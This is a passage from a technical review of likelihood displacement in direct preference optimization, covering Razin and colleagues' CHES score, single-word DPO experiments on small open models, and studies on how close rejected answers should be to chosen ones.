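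This explains how probability can shift to unintended outputs, but it doesn't identify the pairs for which this will happen. In Llama-3-8B, the perpendicular part was 1.4 times as long as the parallel part for the opposites "Yes" and "No", but only 1.1 times as long for the near-synonyms "Sure" and "Yes".

A gain in log-probability also matters little for a token that starts out very unlikely. A gain of 2.9 raises a token's probability from one in a million to only about one in 55,000. To absorb a noticeable share of the lost probability early on, a token must align with the difference and already be fairly likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasizes the second condition and gives a theorem that probability may flow to non-preferred outputs that were likely before DPO began. In its experiment, such an output gained while the chosen answers also gained and the rejected ones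 fell, so an unwanted output can gain even without displacement.

### Long answers and the CHES score

A longer answer has a hidden embedding at every position. Write $h^+_k$ for the one that predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer and $h^-_k$ for its counterpart in the rejected answer. In the theorem for long answers, the unembedding terms that can pull the chosen answer down concern only the first token at which the two answers differ. The bracket also gains two double sums:

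$$-\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'} \langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'} \rangle \;+\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'} \langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'} \rangle$$

These sums arise because all positions use the same unembeddings. Adjusting a token's unembedding for one position also changes that token's logit at every other position, and the change is largest where the hidden embedding points in a similar direction.

Each coefficient $\alpha$ is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at two positions and lies between −2 and 2. The error at a position is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. For the token that actually comes next, the entry is 1 minus its predicted probability. For every other token, it is the negative of its predicted probability.

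To obtain the CHES score, Razin and colleagues set every $\alpha^-$ and $\alpha^+$ to 1. The double sums then collapse into inner products of the summed embeddings $H^+$ and $H^-$. Dropping the remaining terms and reversing the sign, so that a higher score means a stronger downward push, gives the formula from the first section, which one can also write as a single inner product:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2 = \langle H^+,\; H^- - H^+ \rangle$$

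The second form matches the first-order formula from the previous section, in which the chosen answer's probability falls in proportion to $\langle g^+, g^- - g^+ \rangle$, except that CHES uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. This takes much less compute, since a single forward pass over the dataset provides all the embeddings.

The simplification is based on the finding that, across three models and two datasets, an average of more than 69% of the coefficients were positive. Up to 31% may therefore have the wrong sign in the score, and the percentage doesn't reflect how large the coefficients are. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative share is not negligible and rely on their experiments to justify the simplification.

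The shortcut is least accurate at positions that matter for near-duplicates in wording. For a closing bracket that the model predicts with near certainty, every coefficient is almost zero, but CHES gives the bracket full weight. At the first token where the answers differ, the model predicts the same probabilities $p$ for both, and the coefficient for tokens $a$ and $b$ is $-p_a - p_b + \sum_z p_z^2$. With the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 from the earlier calculation, the coefficient is −0.36, but CHES uses +1. The score therefore has the wrong sign at the position where "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ, unless some third token is much more likely than both $a$ and $b$.

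Later theory on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the coefficients. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes "lazy likelihood displacement" under GRPO, in which correct answers lose probability or barely gain any. For models that call outside tools, a theorem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes this to similar hidden embeddings and to a low likelihood of the incorrect answers. The second factor matters because the model's prediction errors on unlikely answers are large, which makes their coefficients large. The CHES score sets every coefficient to 1, so it doesn't reflect this factor, and a low score doesn't rule out harm from a very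 unlikely rejected answer.

Another weakness of the theory is that it treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, so changing the embedding after "Take 5" leaves the one after "Take 50" unchanged. A real network computes both with the same layers from nearly the same text, so they will tend to move together. This coupling is probably strongest for answers that differ by one edit.

### What the score measures

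CHES is positive when the cosine between $H^+$ and $H^-$ exceeds $\lVert H^+ \rVert / \lVert H^- \rVert$. This is how length leaks into the score. In the table below, the chosen answer has 10 tokens and an average hidden embedding of (1, 0), so $H^+$ is (10, 0). The last column gives Razin and colleagues' length-normalized version, which divides each sum by the answer's number of tokens and so compares averages:

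$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \frac{\langle H^+, H^- \rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|} - \frac{\lVert H^+ \rVert^2}{|y^+|^2}$$

| Rejected answer | Tokens | Average embedding | CHES | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the chosen answer | 10 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Close in hidden embeddings | 10 | (0.98, 0.2) | −2 | −0.02 |
| Different | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | −40 | −0.4 |
| Different and longer | 20 | (0.6, 0.8) | +20 | −0.4 |
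| Same direction and longer | 20 | (1, 0) | +100 | 0 |

A different answer of 20 tokens gets a higher raw similarity score than an exact copy. This can happen with real answers too. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different UltraFeedback answers were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected answer nearly always raise the score.

Razin and colleagues print some of the top-scoring UltraFeedback pairs, which don't look like near-duplicates. One pair consists of two separately written tutorials on braiding hair, of 268 and 564 tokens. In another, the chosen answer is a six-week exercise plan and the rejected one keeps repeating the same line about bench presses. One of the lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token rejected answer that contains no recipe.

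The effect of length isn't necessarily an error, because the score is meant to predict a fall in the chosen answer's log-probability. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a long rejected answer contributes more terms to the gradient and can have a larger effect. But a high raw score doesn't prove that two answers are alike. If training on high-scoring pairs lowers the chosen answers' log-probabilities, the length of the rejected answers could be responsible, as well as their similarity to the chosen ones.

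Normalizing mostly removes this ambiguity. In the table, doubling the length of the rejected answer no longer changes its score, and the close answer now ranks above both of the different ones. A rejected answer can still score higher than an exact copy, which scores 0, because the average embeddings vary in norm. For example, a rejected answer with an average of (1.2, 0.5) would score +0.2. If all the averages had the same norm, 0 would be the highest possible score, and only answers with identical averages could reach it. Normalizing also moves the score further from the theorem, which adds up contributions from every token.

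### Other pairs in the dataset, and other answers

A further theorem covers datasets with many one-token pairs and no repeated prompts. For a prompt $x$ whose chosen token is $y^+$, a second pair that prefers $\tilde{y}^+$ to $\tilde{y}^-$ on another prompt $\tilde{x}$ contributes a positive weight times $\alpha \langle h_x, h_{\tilde{x}} \rangle$, where

$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde{y}^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde{y}^-] + \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}^- \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}^+ \mid x)$$

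and each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Return to the prompt where "No" has probability 0.8 and "Never" and "Yes" have 0.1 each. If the second pair also prefers "No" to "Never", $\alpha$ is 1 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. When the two hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, this pair pushes "No" up on the first prompt. If the second pair prefers "Yes" to "No", $\alpha$ is −1 + 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.3, and it pushes "No" down.

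A second pair can also do harm without contradicting the first. Suppose that in a larger vocabulary the second pair prefers "Sure" to "Perhaps", and the model gives these tokens 5% and 1% on the first prompt. Then $\alpha$ is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Training on the second pair raises the probability of "Sure" on the first prompt, and part of that increase comes from "No".

These predictions hold only if the prompts' hidden embeddings are positively aligned. Razin and colleagues found that all the inner products between these embeddings were positive in three models, but their prompts all used the same template and were about the same subject, whether the ends justify the means. A more varied dataset might show less alignment.

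Surprisingly, the theory predicts a favourable result for agreeing pairs, because a dataset that repeats one preference should support its own chosen token. But this prediction leaves out a possible source of harm. The theory gives each prompt a free hidden embedding, so pairs on different prompts affect each other only through the unembeddings. In a real network, prompts share the layers that produce their hidden embeddings, so a step that moves one prompt's embedding in a harmful direction will probably move those of similar prompts too. The theorem therefore doesn't address the earlier worry that a single kind of edit could make the downward shifts accumulate through these shared layers.

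For long answers, Razin and colleagues derive the rate of change for any third answer. It depends on how well the answer's first token aligns with $W^+ - W^-$, where $W^+$ and $W^-$ now refer to the first tokens of the pair, and on inner products between the answer's hidden embeddings and those of the two training answers. The coefficients on these inner products can take either sign. They are mostly positive for the chosen answer, but nobody has established the typical sign for an arbitrary answer. We can therefore use the formula to compute the rate for a particular answer, but not to predict whether the gains generally go to paraphrases, opposites or nonsense, a question Razin and colleagues leave open.

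When the two answers have nearly the same wording, the theory is more specific about what happens where they diverge. If the preferred answer has "5" after "Take" and the rejected one has "50", training moves their shared hidden embedding along the unembedding of "5" minus that of "50". Any other token whose unembedding aligns with this direction can gain probability, including another wrong dose.

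## Experiments with single words and ranked subsets of data

If the theory is right, a chosen answer can become less likely even when a model trains on a single pair of one-word answers. Razin and colleagues tested this, then tested whether the CHES score identifies the pairs in ordinary preference data that make the chosen answers less likely.

### One prompt and one word

The prompts come from Persona, a dataset of statements that express a personality trait or an attitude. Each prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer is a single token. Razin and colleagues used 1,000 statements for or against the view that the ends justify the means. They first fine-tuned each model for one pass over these prompts. For statements that endorse the view, they randomly assigned labels such as "No", "Never" and "Maybe", and for the others, labels such as "Yes" and "Sure".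 They then trained on one randomly picked prompt with DPO for 100 steps, always with the same chosen and rejected word.

They did this ten times for each pair of words, with randomly chosen prompts, on three small open models from 2024. They discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so that erratic optimization could not explain a fall in the chosen word's probability. The table shows the chosen word's largest fall during training, averaged over the remaining runs. The last column is for identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that penalizes the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and a fixed target.

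| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO after fine-tuning | DPO without fine-tuning | IPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
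| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

The most striking result came from training a fine-tuned OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and its increase was among the three largest in all eight runs that passed the filter. On these prompts, a model that answers "Yes" endorses the view it would reject by answering "No" or "Never".

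The displacement was catastrophic at first, when "Yes" gained the most probability, but it later became benign. By step 25, the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a leading space and a lowercase "n". By step 100, that token and its capitalized form had gained 0.40 and 0.44. The tokenizer treats each of these as a different token from plain "No", so the chosen token can have a probability of 0.01 while the model nearly always gives some form of the right answer.

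Each fall in the table is the largest drop between any two steps, so it doesn't necessarily begin at the start of training. Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning is an extreme example. "Sure" had gained 0.88 by step 5, then lost almost everything to " certain", which had gained 0.93 by step 25. By step 100, "Sure" had gained 0.99. Under DPO after fine-tuning, the chosen word was among the three biggest gainers at step 100 in every surviving run for four of the six combinations. Likelihood displacement is a fall from start to finish, so those four combinations don't show it on average.

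The recoveries also show a limit of the simplest version of the theory. In the earlier three-token example, where the hidden embedding keeps moving in one direction, the chosen word's probability can rise and then fall, but it can't recover. The probability of "Sure" did recover, so the unembeddings or the lower layers must have changed enough to affect it. The upward push from trainable unembeddings is a plausible cause.

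How much the temporary falls matter depends on how long people train. A normal DPO run trains on each pair only once or a few times, so the first steps on a pair are probably a better guide to what happens in such a run than the hundredth, unless the dataset contains many similar pairs.

### Does similarity make the fall larger?

"No" and "Never" are close in meaning, as are "Sure" and "Yes", while "Yes" and "No" are opposites. If closeness in meaning determined the size of the fall, the first two pairs should show larger falls than the third, but they did in only five of the nine comparisons in the table. Under DPO after fine-tuning, Llama's "Yes" fell by 0.96 against "No", but its "Sure" fell by only 0.59 against "Yes".

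Similarity had a clearer effect on which words gained probability. When DPO trained the fine-tuned models to prefer "Yes" to "No", the words that gained notably were other forms of "yes". When the pair was similar, words with a different or opposite meaning gained, though sometimes in only a few runs. When Llama was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the top three gainers at step 5 in just one of the five surviving runs. The evidence that training on near-synonyms can promote an opposite is therefore strong for OLMo-1B and weaker for the other two models. Gemma-2B showed a large early gain for "Yes" over "No" and "Never" only when it had not been fine-tuned beforehand.

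A rising loss is itself a kind of instability, so the discarded runs are also relevant. Across all three training set-ups, the loss for Llama-3-8B rose in 13 of 30 runs with "Sure" preferred over "Yes", but in only 3 of 30 with "Yes" preferred over "No". That fits the idea that similar answers make training erratic. But OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B showed no such difference, and with only two pairs of words per model, the cause could easily be something specific to "Sure".

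### Which explanations the design rules out

Razin and colleagues recount several earlier explanations for the falling probability of chosen answers. Tajwar and colleagues blamed limited model capacity and the presence of many training examples, Pal and colleagues pointed to multiple examples or output tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues, in a later paper, blamed the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary for the probability to fall. It fell even when the training data was a single example with one-token answers, and a model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity to learn one preference between two words. It also fell without the initial fine-tuning.

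Any of these factors can still worsen the problem. Fine-tuning evidently mattered for OLMo-1B, whose probability of "No" fell to 0.01 after fine-tuning but only to 0.85 without it.

The IPO runs are a weaker check than they appear. Hu, He and Wipf, in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), point out that the DPO and IPO losses both depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With a single pair, the two losses therefore push the parameters in the same direction at any given point, as long as IPO hasn't reached its target. Razin and colleagues set IPO's coefficient to 0.01, which puts the target at a difference of 50, far above the margins that matter here. They also had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of DPO's because higher rates made IPO unstable.

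IPO should then follow roughly the same path more slowly, and OLMo-1B appears to do that. With "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.05 at step 5 and 0.50 at step 25, but by step 100 the probability had moved to " no". So the small falls in the chosen answer's probability for Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B under IPO may only mean that training stopped early, and they aren't good evidence that IPO protects the chosen answer.

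### Ranking ordinary pairs by similarity

One-word answers differ greatly from chat data, so Razin and colleagues also used two standard preference datasets, taking 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and all 9,691 pairs from the human-labelled part of AlpacaFarm. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES score and selected five subsets of 512 pairs, from the bottom of the ranking, around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and from the top. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one pass, which took only 16 updates of 32 pairs each, and measured how the average log-probability of its chosen answers changed. They averaged each result over three runs.

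They then repeated the procedure with two other rankings. One used edit distance divided by length. The other used the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of each answer, which compares the model's internal states after it has processed each full answer.

On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking matched the results perfectly for every model. The higher the percentile, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The other two rankings predicted almost nothing. With them, the chosen answers became more likely at nearly every percentile, and the few decreases were small. Razin and colleagues report similar findings on AlpacaFarm, with IPO, and with learning rates five times higher or half as high.

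This is good evidence that CHES predicts which pairs lower the chosen answers' probability over a short run. It is much less clear that similarity is the reason, because the raw score also depends on length, and length alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose every token in both answers contributes the same gradient $c$, so that the answers differ only in length. With 10 chosen tokens and 20 rejected ones, the first-order formula gives a change in the chosen answer's log-probability proportional to

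$$\langle g^+, g^+ - g^- \rangle = 10 \times (10 - 20)\,\lVert c \rVert^2 = -100\,\lVert c \rVert^2$$

If the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 10, the result is 20 × (20 − 10) = +200. The chosen answer's probability falls when it is shorter than the rejected answer and rises when it is longer, as it did at the two ends of the CHES ranking.

Real tokens don't all have the same gradient, but a modest shared component would be enough, because it adds up over hundreds of tokens while unrelated components largely cancel. The obvious control is to rank the pairs by difference in length and check whether that order matches as well. Neither edit distance nor the last-embedding measure shows which answer is longer, so outperforming them doesn't rule out length as the explanation. The length-normalized score would be a better test of similarity.

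### The dispute over edit distance

The edit-distance result seems to contradict Pal and colleagues, who named small edit distances as a cause of falling probability. Razin and colleagues accept that Pal and colleagues showed the effect "in controlled settings", but argue that edit distance is not indicative "in more general settings". They also list Pal's theoretical analysis among those limited to simple cases, such as pairs that differ by a single token.

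These claims can both be true. Pal's claim is about what happens when the two answers are almost the same text, while the ranking experiment tests whether edit distance sorts ordinary chat answers usefully. The closest subset in that experiment is the closest tenth of the 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A percentile doesn't indicate how close those pairs are, and two people or models answering an open question separately rarely produce texts that differ by one word.

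If 50 of the 5,000 pairs (1%) were near-duplicates in wording, all 50 would land in the closest subset and make up about a tenth of its 512 pairs. Even if the log-probability of each of their chosen answers fell by 5, a gain of 1 on each of the other 462 would raise the subset's average by about 0.4. The same dilution could occur in the AlpacaFarm subsets, although 512 pairs are only about 5% of that dataset.

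The CHES ranking doesn't isolate near-duplicates in wording either. Because a longer rejected answer can outscore an exact copy of the chosen answer, the top subset is likely to consist mostly of pairs with long rejected answers. A pair whose answers differ by one digit would rank lower, among pairs that have little in common with it.

The experiment gives a good reason not to filter general chat data by edit distance, but little reason to think that a dataset of one-word corrections is safe. Testing its safety would require a dataset made entirely of such corrections and a comparison set with the same prompts, the same chosen answers, and rejected answers of equal length but different wording. Even then, the first-order theory predicts mixed results, because edit distance doesn't indicate the direction in which an edit changes the gradient.

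### When an update spreads to other answers

The ranking experiment measures only the chosen answers in each subset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also looked at answers outside the training pair. After a single DPO update on one pair, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. The probability of an unrelated answer barely changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the training data.

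This form of spillover is harmless and doesn't conflict with the single-word experiments, in which the chosen words also often gained probability in the first few steps and fell later.

Kim and colleagues then applied one update computed from a whole set of pairs, and this time many of the chosen answers lost probability. Their theorem predicts the opposite. Under it, an answer's probability rises if the answer wins its comparisons more often in the data than the current model predicts. An answer that has won its only comparison has a win rate of 100%, and the model's predicted rate is below 100% for any finite margin, so the answer should always gain probability. The theorem leaves out how updating on one answer affects another, and Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to answers with related meanings.

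That explanation is plausible because the theory predicts that one pair can lower the probability of another pair's chosen answer. A filter that compares only the two answers within each pair would miss this effect. However, comparing one pair with many doesn't show that meaning is the cause, because adding pairs also adds differences in length, shared formatting and all the other ways answers affect each other through shared parameters. A more convincing test would keep the number of pairs fixed and vary only how closely their answers are related.

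## Data-selection studies: how close the rejected answer should be

Researchers who train image-recognition systems ran into the problem of overly hard negatives years before DPO existed. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn a photograph of a face into a point in space, with photographs of the same person close together. Each training example consists of three photographs: an anchor, a positive that shows the same person and a negative that shows someone else. If the network places them at $a$, $p$ and $n$, the loss is

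$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert a - p \rVert^2 - \lVert a - n \rVert^2 + 0.2\right)$$

Suppose the positive is at a squared distance of 0.3 from the anchor. A negative at 0.9 gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from it. A negative at 0.1 gives a loss of 0.4, which the network can learn from, but Schroff and colleagues found that picking the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, until it placed every photograph at the same point. They also warned that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples. They instead used "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but close enough to keep the loss above zero, in this case at a squared distance between 0.3 and 0.5.

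The parallel with DPO is loose. DPO never gives a pair a loss of exactly zero, and at the first step it gives easy and hard pairs the same weight. But both difficulties that Schroff and colleagues described also arise in studies of preference data. A rejected answer may cause trouble because it is too close to the chosen one or because it isn't actually worse, and the studies often don't show which.

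### What a close pair can teach

Mathematics is a natural source of close pairs because a wrong solution often goes wrong at a single step. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use this in PACE, a method in which a model corrects its own mistakes. The model first writes two solutions to a problem. If exactly one is correct, the two form an ordinary pair, and if both are correct, PACE skips the problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model a failed attempt and the correct final answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. PACE then deletes the final answer from the correction and checks that the model can still reach it from the remaining steps. If it can, the correction becomes the chosen answer and the failed attempt becomes the rejected one. The model trains on all the pairs with DPO, and the process runs four times.

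Rao and colleagues claim, without deriving it, that hard negatives like these maximize the "information gain per update". They point to the weight in DPO's gradient, but that weight starts out the same for every pair, so it isn't larger for close ones.

Fisher information, a standard measure of how tightly data pin down a parameter, even points the other way. In the log-linear model from the theory section, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two answers' features, a single comparison provides

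$$\beta^2\, \sigma(m)\, \sigma(-m)\, \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

along the direction of $\delta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of zero, this comes to 0.0025 if $\delta$ has length 1 and 0.000025 if it has length 0.1. A pair that is ten times closer therefore carries a hundredth of the information.

The better argument for close pairs is that they isolate specific mistakes. In the earlier programming example, training against the almost-right program corrected only the mistaken lower limit. Comparing `max(xs)` with `min(xs)` gives a stronger signal, but about a choice a competent model already makes correctly. So close pairs should help most when a model is nearly right and keeps making the same few mistakes.

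### Near-misses in mathematics and puzzles

Rao and colleagues measured closeness with a sentence encoder, a separate network that converts a text into a vector. The cosine similarity between the corrected and failed solutions averaged about 0.95. Similarities were lower and more spread out for pairs from their baseline, DPO-R1, which samples up to 16 solutions to each problem and pairs one that an automatic verifier accepts (the chosen answer) with a randomly picked one that fails (the rejected answer). Cosine similarity is a looser measure than edit distance, because two solutions to one problem can differ in many words and still get a high score.

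The most useful evidence comes from variants of PACE on Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 |
| PACE with random rejected answers | 19.8 |
| PACE, but the model doesn't see its error when writing the correction | 18.0 |
| PACE without the check on corrections | 21.0 |
| Ordinary pairs only (DPO-R1 with two samples) | 21.7 |
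| Supervised training on the corrected solutions | 11.0 |

Replacing the rejected answers with random ones lowered performance by 2.4 points, leaving the model below the one trained only on ordinary pairs. This supports using close pairs, but the replacement may have changed more than closeness. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of "hard, on-policy negatives". A failed attempt is similar to its correction and was written by the model itself, whereas a random answer may have neither property.

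Adding the corrected pairs to ordinary ones also improves accuracy only a little. PACE beat DPO-R1 with two samples by 0.5 points on Llama, where each score had a spread of ±0.5, and by 0.8 and 0.9 points on two Qwen3 models. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, run without a separate thinking phase, DPO-R1 with 16 samples scored 36.3 and PACE scored 34.1. The saving in computation is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. On the three larger models, PACE roughly matched or beat DPO-R1 with 16 samples in at most a quarter of the processing time.

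Training on these close pairs didn't make the models collapse. Llama's accuracy rose in every round, from 19.8 to 22.2. Its outputs also drifted little from the reference model, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.0029, against 0.0071 for DPO-R1 with 16 samples. But DPO-R1 with two samples drifted by only 0.0031, so the small drift probably comes from sampling few solutions rather than from the closeness of the pairs. Neither accuracy nor drift shows whether the corrected solutions became less likely.

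Puzzles allow finer control over the rejected answer. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles that show a few coloured grids, each transformed by the same hidden rule, and ask for the result of applying the rule to a new grid. Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, took models that had already been through supervised training on such puzzles and trained them further with DPO. The chosen answer was the correct grid, and the rejected answer was a near-miss that they made in one of three ways:

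- They altered the correct grid directly with one of 28 transformations, such as shifting the whole picture, thickening its shapes or changing 5% of the cells.
- They took a program that solves the puzzle, reversed one recurring step in it and ran the result.
- They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the puzzle's program into something close to the opposite rule.

The first method controls how similar the rejected answer is to the correct one. The other two control how similar the rules behind the answers are, but a small change to a rule can produce a very different grid. In all three cases the label is nearly certain because the rule determines the correct answer. If a transformation leaves the grid unchanged, the two answers are identical and the pair produces no update.

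Across three models and six benchmarks, DPO improved on supervised training by an average of 2.48 points, using whichever kind of rejected answer worked best in each case. With a single family of grid transformations chosen in advance, the average gain is between 1.66 and 2.04 points over the five benchmarks where all four families apply. The 2.48 average falls to 1.68 without one small benchmark, whose scores are all multiples of 1/46. The largest gain, 8.70 points, came from that benchmark and amounts to four more puzzles solved.

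The four families offer a rough test of distance. Random local changes probably leave more cells intact than shifting the whole picture, yet the average gains were almost the same, at 1.66 and 1.78 points. The study did not test plainly wrong rejected grids, so it shows that models can learn from near-misses without collapsing, but not that near-misses work better than distant answers.

Repeating the same kinds of error may matter more than how close the rejected answer is to the chosen one. With rules rewritten by GPT-5.4, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.12 after training on 100 edited puzzles, 59.13 after 200 and 59.62 after 400. Yang and colleagues attribute the dip to GPT-5.4 repeating a few kinds of wrong rule, which could bias the trained model until the data became more varied. This resembles the earlier concern that a single kind of edit could push many chosen answers in the same direction.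 But the benchmark has only 400 puzzles, so the dip amounts to about four of them.

DPO also barely changed the models' scores on the main ARC benchmark when they answered without extra search. Llama's score rose from 12.37 to 12.62, and Qwen3-4B's stayed at 23.50. The gains appeared when the models could adapt to each puzzle, produce many candidates and choose among them. Yang and colleagues attribute slightly more than half of the additional solved puzzles to better choices among candidates the models had already produced. These choices can improve even if the correct grid becomes less likely, as long as the wrong candidates lose more probability. The rest came from correct grids the models had not produced before, which is harder to explain if the correct answers were losing much probability.

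### Rejected answers the model would rarely give

A rejected answer can also be too different from the chosen one to teach the model anything. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor neither argues with a reluctant client nor drops the subject. They call arguing "confrontation" and dropping the subject "capitulation", and each rejected reply displayed one of these failures.

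At first, all the rejected replies came from another language model playing a bad counsellor. Training on these scripted replies raised reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, to nearly 0.8, but the model's own replies hardly changed. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, where 50% means no difference, a model trained against confrontation won 48.2% of the time on keeping the client's goal in view and 54.2% on respecting the client's autonomy. When the researchers added the model's own failed replies, these win rates changed to 40.0% and 60.7%. They conclude that training on scripted replies only made answers that the model already avoided less likely.

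This is plausible, because making an unlikely answer even less likely increases the margin without affecting what the model normally writes, but the experiment doesn't establish it. An appendix on training settings attributes the same 48.2% and 54.2% to too small an update. Those early runs made one pass over the data, while the later ones made three at twice the learning rate and with a different $\beta$.

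In the later runs, Qwen3-8B confronted the client in 35% of its sampled replies before training and capitulated in 8.5%. DPO on 527 pairs with confrontational rejected replies changed its behaviour on both measures. DPO on 499 pairs with capitulating rejected replies left it near parity, at 51.8% and 53.2%. The two runs used the same settings and datasets of similar size, so the difference probably reflects how often the model makes each mistake. The other two models showed a similar contrast, but their capitulation sets had only 20 and 47 pairs, too few to support a conclusion.

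"Hard" in this study means likely under the model, not similar to the chosen answer. In one example from the paper, the chosen reply acknowledges the client's uncertainty and asks what feels most important, while the rejected one tells the client to set a date for quitting alcohol and look into an inpatient program. The two replies share almost no wording. The rejected ARC grids, by contrast, are very close to the chosen answers, but a program generated them and they were not sampled from the model. They still improved the results, so a rejected answer doesn't have to be on-policy to be useful.

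Medical questions seem to need rejected answers that are close to the correct one, because a correct answer and a dangerous one can differ by one drug name. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) used DPO as a baseline on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. They used the text of the correct option as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the three wrong options. The table compares DPO with supervised training on the correct answers.

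| Model | Exact match: supervised | Exact match: DPO | Word overlap: supervised | Word overlap: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 | 0.640 | 0.124 | 0.113 |

DPO did worse on exact match for two of the three models. It did worse for all three on word overlap (Token-F1), Tanna and Jindal's main measure, though the difference for Phi-3-mini is negligible. They blame the random rejected answers, which they consider too arbitrary to teach a model with strong medical knowledge. However, they ran DPO only once per model and did not try near-miss answers, so they compared two training methods, not two kinds of rejected answer. Exam writers also tend to choose plausible wrong options, so even a random one may be fairly close in meaning to the correct answer.

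Tanna and Jindal's scores don't fit their definition of an exact match, which requires the response to reproduce the reference answer verbatim. Any such response has a word overlap of 1, so an exact-match rate of 0.680 implies an average overlap of at least 0.680, but the reported average is 0.145. The exact-match score presumably counts any response that contains the reference answer. If so, Llama's gain could partly reflect longer responses.

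The training loss is a better clue to what went wrong. It dropped to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B near step 400, then rose to a plateau. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with a loss of 0.030 has a margin of about 3.5, so its two log-ratios differ by about 35, which is very large for an answer that may be only a drug name. The models evidently learned to separate the pairs very quickly and then kept pushing them further apart, whereas close pairs tend to stall training.

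### Filtering and reordering the hard pairs

Other researchers see the hardest pairs as the problem. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, argue that ambiguous pairs can dominate the gradient when the reference model's preferences differ from people's. Their method, RAPPO, filters each batch during training. It first computes how likely the reference model finds the chosen answer relative to the rejected one:

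$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

If this ratio is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the pair counts as unaligned. RAPPO ranks the unaligned pairs by their current loss, discards the $q$ pairs with the highest loss and trains on the rest.

Zhu and colleagues tested different settings on a task where a reward model scores the generated text. The last column is for SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model.

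| Batch size and threshold | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=4$ | $q=8$ | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, $\tau = 1.0$ | 1.702 | 1.748 | 1.733 | 1.711 | 1.660 |
| 32, $\tau = 0.8$ | 1.658 | 1.672 | 1.677 | 1.651 | 1.554 |
| 32, $\tau = 1.0$ | 1.663 | 1.679 | 1.681 | 1.643 | 1.554 |
| 32, $\tau = 1.2$ | 1.665 | 1.681 | 1.683 | 1.660 | 1.554 |

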